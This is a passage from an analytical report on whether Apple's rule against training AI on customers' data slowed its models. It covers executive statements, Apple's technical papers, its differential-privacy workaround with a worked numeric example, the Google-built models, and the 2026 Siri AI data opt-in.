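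The capability charge depends on privacy having had real power over AI decisions, but here a privacy objection from the most senior AI executive failed. In 2016, by contrast, three specialists and an executive could hold up a product for a year. However, the later decision was about which outside company would receive users' questions, and it did not change the rule against training on customers' data. Borrowing a stronger model let Apple keep that rule and still offer better answers. Apple did so again with Siri AI, this time with Google.

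### What the executives answered

Lovejoy (2024), in *Tim Cook defends Apple coming late to AI with four words*, noted a report that many people inside Apple thought the company was very late. Cook disagreed. His answer in October 2024 was "Not first, but best", and he compared AI with other innovations on which Apple had taken its time. This reply addresses lateness but not data. It also fits badly with Ma's 2025 report that the June 2024 demonstration surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen working versions of the features.

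In August 2025 Cook told employees at a headquarters meeting that AI was "sort of ours to grab". He promised to spend what it took and said that Apple had hired 12,000 people in the past year, 40 percent of them in research and development. Federighi said at the same meeting that rebuilding Siri from end to end had "given us the results we needed" and would allow a bigger upgrade than the one Apple had announced. Before the meeting, Federighi had already let engineers build features with outside open-source models. Previously they could use only Apple's own.

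Apple's leaders changed the company's spending, staff, architecture and use of outside models a year or more before they asked users for data to train foundation models. Those changes address the rival causes, which is some evidence that the leaders thought those causes were to blame. It isn't conclusive, because they may have known that the data rule was hurting the models and kept it for reasons of principle or brand.

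Data did come up at a staff meeting early in 2026. heise's *Apple's AI Strategy* quotes Federighi as saying it is "super important that the request to a model remains private". He said the industry normally sends data to a server where the provider can log it, read it and train on it. Of all the replies, this comes closest to addressing the capability charge, but Federighi defended the restriction without saying whether it made the models worse. Cook called Apple's own server chips "tailor-made for our devices".

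Heise, a German technology publisher, inferred that data protection was delaying Siri again, because Google had optimised its large Gemini models for its own chips while Private Cloud Compute ran on Apple's. If that is right, the delay came from protecting users' requests, not from limits on training data. Engineers could solve that problem, and Apple later extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres.

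By October 2026, Apple was answering the charge that it was late to AI by questioning whether the race mattered. MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026) reports that Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told TIME that Apple Intelligence was for "everyday people" and not the "lunatic fringe". In *Apple is right about the wild west of AI*, Lovejoy (2026) agreed with Apple about the dangers of AI and relayed TIME's suggestion that the company hoped to be on the right side of a growing backlash. According to a Hungarian summary, iTouch.hu's *Apple AI* (2026), Joswiak said privacy and the user's experience separate Apple from its competitors. If that summary is fair, his argument supports the marketing charge more than it answers the capability charge.

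Cook's successor, John Ternus, seems less relaxed. In a newsletter of 8 November, Gurman reported that Ternus had told Federighi in a confidential meeting to "accelerate" the software plans, and was frustrated that Apple did not treat AI as urgently as its rivals did. Rechsteiner (2026), in a full account in German in *Bericht*, describes Federighi, who has run Apple's AI work since Giannandrea left at the end of 2025, as an AI sceptic who worries about privacy, safety, jobs and the effects on society. In June Federighi had called privacy in AI "non-negotiable". Ternus has been calmer in public. On an analyst call six days before the newsletter, he suggested that Siri would expand gradually (Prior, 2026).

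AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) describes the report as a sign of continuing internal battles, even though Apple seems to have kept to the strategy Giannandrea set nearly a decade ago. In these accounts, the disagreement is about speed, and Ternus does not ask for looser data rules. It is also unclear how much of Federighi's caution comes from privacy, since he reportedly doubted AI's importance as early as 2014.

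## Evidence from Apple's technical documents and its 2026 change on training data

### What Apple trained its models on

Apple has publicly outlined its training data since its first foundation models appeared in 2024. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the company's paper from that year, lists licensed material, public datasets and web pages collected by Apple's crawler, Applebot, and says the mixture contained no private Apple user data. In *Apple Foundation Language Models*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted the paper's claim that data quality, "much more so than quantity", determines how well a model performs.

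That finding supports Cook's position, because a company that chooses its training text well does not need as much of it as a rival. But the quality of training data also depends on the model's purpose, and Apple had excluded its own users' requests, the most relevant examples for an assistant.

A year later Apple published a successor under the same title, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), with the same exclusion. Apple was not short of text in general. By then Applebot's material covered hundreds of billions of web pages, and Apple trained its server model on 13.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 8,192 of Google's specialised AI chips. Apple had also collected more than 10 billion pairs of images and text, and generated over 5 billion image captions by computer.

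The report also describes how Apple made up for the missing interactions. To teach its models to operate apps, it had annotators type requests into a simulated system stocked with invented but realistic databases. The annotators watched the model act and corrected its mistakes until it finished the task. For other languages, Apple collected hundreds of prompts per language from native speakers, because its raters found translated prompts unnatural. These methods are slower than reading a log of real requests, but a log would not have contained the annotators' corrections. Apple attributed the difficulty of collecting app-use examples to the software and the many steps in each task, not to privacy.

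In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), outside researchers tested Apple's server model. When they gave it five worked examples before each question, it scored noticeably below Apple's published results. It came closer when they gave no examples and asked it to reason step by step. They suspected differences in configuration explained much of the discrepancy with Apple's results. The model trailed Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude by a larger margin, which widened on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

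Those results confirm that Apple was behind, but they are weak evidence that the privacy rules were the reason. Training a model on stored user requests to set timers and answer messages would have taught it little about chemistry or law.

Apple's disclosure dated 1 January 2026 repeated the exclusion but qualified it. If users agree to share Device Analytics, a setting that sends Apple information about device use, Apple may collect "aggregated trends", including trends in the content that Apple Intelligence processes. So even before September 2026, what some users wrote could influence the models, although Apple did not collect the writing itself.

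### The April 2025 workaround

Apple had explained how this works in an April 2025 research post, a month after it postponed the more personal Siri. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) presented the method as a response to Apple's difficulty collecting enough data because of its focus on privacy.

Apple was already using a simpler version for Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a typed description. Apple polls random devices about whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and some devices deliberately answer at random. It sets the amount of randomness so that it can discover only terms that hundreds of people have used. This is a form of differential privacy, which adds noise to individual reports so that only group trends remain visible.

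Polling for fragments does not work for whole emails, so Apple devised another procedure to improve features such as email summaries:

1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, without any knowledge of users' real ones. Apple's example is an invitation to play tennis the next morning.
2. Apple converts each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its language, topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share Device Analytics.
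3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic email that is closest to them.
4. The device returns a noisy vote. Apple can estimate which synthetic emails win most often across all devices, but not which one a particular device chose.
5. Apple uses the winners to generate training or test data. It can also write variations, perhaps changing tennis to soccer, and run another round.

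The real emails never leave the device. Apple learns what kinds of email people commonly receive and trains on imitations.

PYMNTS's *Apple to Tap User Data for LLM Training* incorrectly reported that Apple had found training on synthetic data ineffective. Apple said its method of polling for short prompts was ineffective for longer text. About synthetic data, it conceded only that writing one artificial email is "just the first step" and that a useful set has to cover the topics most common in real messages. A language model alone cannot identify those topics.

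Apple therefore conceded that it needed information about its users, but not that it needed their words. This fits Cook's remark in 2016 that avoiding the trade-off "might take more thinking". It fits less well with the idea that the trade-off was false, because the method took time to develop. When the post appeared, ten months after Apple announced Apple Intelligence, the email method was still running only in test versions of Apple's software. Apple's list of features that would get the Genmoji technique next included Writing Tools and Image Playground, but not conversations with Siri.

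### What the noise hides

A small example shows what this kind of method can and cannot recover. The numbers are an illustration, not Apple's settings.

Suppose Apple wants to know how many people have used a certain feature. Each of 10,000 devices holds the true answer, yes or no. It reports that answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. If 30% of the devices are truly "yes", then:

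- 3,000 devices hold a yes, and about 2,250 of them report it.
- 7,000 devices hold a no, and about 1,750 of them report yes anyway.
- Apple receives about 4,000 yes reports, or 40%.

Apple knows how often devices flip their answers, so it can estimate how many actually used the feature. If nobody had used it, 25% of devices would still report yes, compared with 75% if everybody had. When 40% report yes, the estimated share is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%. This estimate is typically off by about one percentage point because of chance.

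A single report reveals much less. Before a device answers, Apple would put the chance that its owner has used the feature at 30%. A yes raises that chance only to about 56% (2,250 out of 4,000), so the owner can plausibly deny it. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. Here, whether the owner has used the feature changes the probability of either answer by at most a factor of three (0.75 / 0.25 = 3). More noise would bring that factor closer to one but make the estimate less accurate.

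The noise makes estimates less accurate for small groups. With 100 devices instead of 10,000, the typical error grows to about ten points, so a true rate of 30% can easily look like 20% or 40%. Rare uses can't be detected even in the larger group. If the true answer is "yes" for only ten of the 10,000 devices, they add about five yes reports to the 2,500 that noise would produce anyway, while chance moves that total by about 43 in either direction.

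Apple can poll far more than 10,000 devices, which helps, but it promises that unusual prompts will not be discovered. Assistants often fail on unusual requests, such as those with an odd phrasing, a regional name, or a combination of two apps that no engineer expected. The email method also lets devices choose only among messages that a model has already written, so it cannot reveal a kind of message that nobody thought to generate. Nor can Apple learn from a device's choice of the nearest message whether its summary of the real email was any good.

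This is the best technical evidence for the capability charge in Apple's own documents. The workaround can make training data more typical of ordinary use, but it is a poor way to find out what goes wrong in individual conversations. The documents do not show how much that knowledge would have improved Apple's models.

### The models built with Google

In June 2026 Apple introduced the five models in its third generation of foundation models, which it described as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and three on Private Cloud Compute. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, uses Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

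Apple's human graders preferred the new models to the old ones. On general text, they favoured the main server model on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. They preferred the new small on-device model to the old one by a smaller margin, 45.6% to 23.3%. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text responses by roughly 10% over the main server model.

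Apple reported these results while it still excluded users' data from training. Such a large improvement counts against the claim that the exclusion made good models impossible. But the graders worked for Apple and compared Apple's models with each other, so the new models could be much better than the old ones and still be worse than competitors' models.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple distilled the new models from unspecified Google Gemini models. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's abilities without using its original training data. If Google trained those Gemini models partly on its own users' data, Apple's models may have benefited from that data indirectly. This would not have broken Apple's promise, which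 covered only Apple's users. Neither company has published enough detail to show whether it happened.

The partnership also invited a privacy objection, because Cook had spent years criticising companies that collect personal data to sell advertising, and some of his customers' requests would now go to data centres owned by the largest of them. One answer is in the headline of MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). That claim is compatible with distillation, because the Gemini assistant is a Google product distinct from the models behind it. Federighi called privacy in AI "non-negotiable" that month, and Apple promised its usual server protections in Google's data centres too. In July it began warning users about features that use those data centres (Christoffel, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, 2026).

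These answers leave open whether Apple's models owe anything to data that Google collected under looser rules.

Other objections had little to do with Google. Klosowski warned of "a slew of privacy complications" in the new Siri and pointed out that Apple had merged it with Spotlight, the phone's search feature, so people who pull down the screen just to find an app are now using Siri too. A commenter quoted in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) complained that iOS 27 had removed the single switch for turning off all Apple Intelligence features, so users must now disable them one by one.

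### The request in iOS 27

Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September 2026. It asked anyone who turned on the feature to "help improve foundation models and Siri" by letting the company collect and use their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate. Miller reported that the two choices on the screen were "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now".

Apple had changed its public promise shortly before. MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, a German article published the same day, compared versions of Apple's June post on the new models. Until the end of August, the post had excluded all users' data from training. Apple then added an exception for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models.

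MacTechNews credited Apple with asking openly, whereas many AI companies store whole conversations and mention it in the small print. It was less impressed by the screen's design, because the button for agreeing is a prominent blue while the one for declining is grey, and "Not Now" suggests that the request will appear again. Users who agree can opt out later in the settings, according to AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data*.

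AppleInsider called the change a reversal of Apple's stance on customer data, and the German publisher Heise called it a "backflip". AppleInsider also noted that "review personnel" may examine the data, and said it was unclear whether they would work for Apple or an outside company. The question is sensitive for Apple, which had settled a lawsuit over Siri recordings the year before.

Miller, by contrast, stressed that "nothing is changing about the type of data Apple collects" from people who opt in. Apple had asked for the same Siri, Dictation and Translate data before, and the only change was that it would now also use the data for foundation models.

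The terms of the older programme support him on collection. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* says the company may store the audio, transcripts and Siri's replies of people who opt in, along with the approximate location of their device. Apple may keep this material for up to two years and use it to fine-tune Siri, as it may with the data it keeps by default. It may keep the small part reviewed by graders beyond two years, and those graders could see relevant details such as the names of a user's contacts. Only Apple employees could listen to the audio.

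But the purpose has changed, and Apple's promise about foundation models was about how it would use the data. In January 2025 Apple had said that it used opted-in recordings "solely" to help improve Siri. The data may also become more revealing, even if its type stays the same. The old Siri mostly handled short commands, while Siri AI holds conversations and can search a user's messages, so a stored reply could include something written by a friend who never agreed to share anything. Apple says it does not link the data to an Apple Account and takes steps to remove personal details.

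It is therefore fair to call the rule change a "reversal", but not a broken promise, since Apple altered the wording before the public release and asks each user first. AppleInsider goes too far in saying that Apple had assured customers it had no need for their data. Apple said in its technical documents that it did not use the data. Cook came closer to saying that nobody needed it, though even his "bunk" remark was about companies that want all of a person's data.

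The old rule may also have been less strict than it sounded. In April 2025 AppleInsider's *When you report bugs on iOS some content may be used* reported that people who sent Apple bug reports from test software apparently could not opt out of letting the company use the uploaded content for AI training. Bug reports can contain personal material, though they differ from ordinary conversations with Siri.

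### How much the request reveals

Apple gave up a simple, absolute promise and accepted some embarrassing headlines to ask for this data. It is also extending the programme. In October, MacRumors found the same request in test software for the Apple TV. This is reasonable evidence that Apple expects real interactions to improve its models.

The 2026 change is weaker evidence that Apple had come to regret the old rule. Apple had long improved Siri with recordings from users who opted in, and it could do so without training its foundation models on them as long as Siri ran mainly on separate, older software. Siri AI runs on the foundation models, so to keep improving Siri with users' recordings, Apple more or less had to allow those recordings into foundation-model training. Apple may therefore have made the new request as much because of Siri's redesign as because of a change of mind about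 privacy.

Apple probably decided to revise its promise while Cook was still chief executive. The revised promise appeared around the time John Ternus took over on 1 September, but Apple would normally settle a setup screen and its legal terms well before a release. The timing therefore does not show that Ternus abandoned Cook's policy.

AppleInsider's stronger claim, that Apple "realistically needs" customer data to make Siri AI work well, does not follow from the request. Apple began asking the public for the data on the day it released Siri AI, so the assistant it released was built without data gathered under the new permission. If that assistant was good, Apple had managed to build it under the old rule with Google's help, and if it was disappointing, missing user data is one of several possible reasons.

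If Siri improves in 2027, the recordings may be part of the reason, but so may newer Gemini technology, more computing power and another year of engineering. Only Apple has the data to separate these causes, and it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the shared interactions and one without, and test both on the same requests.
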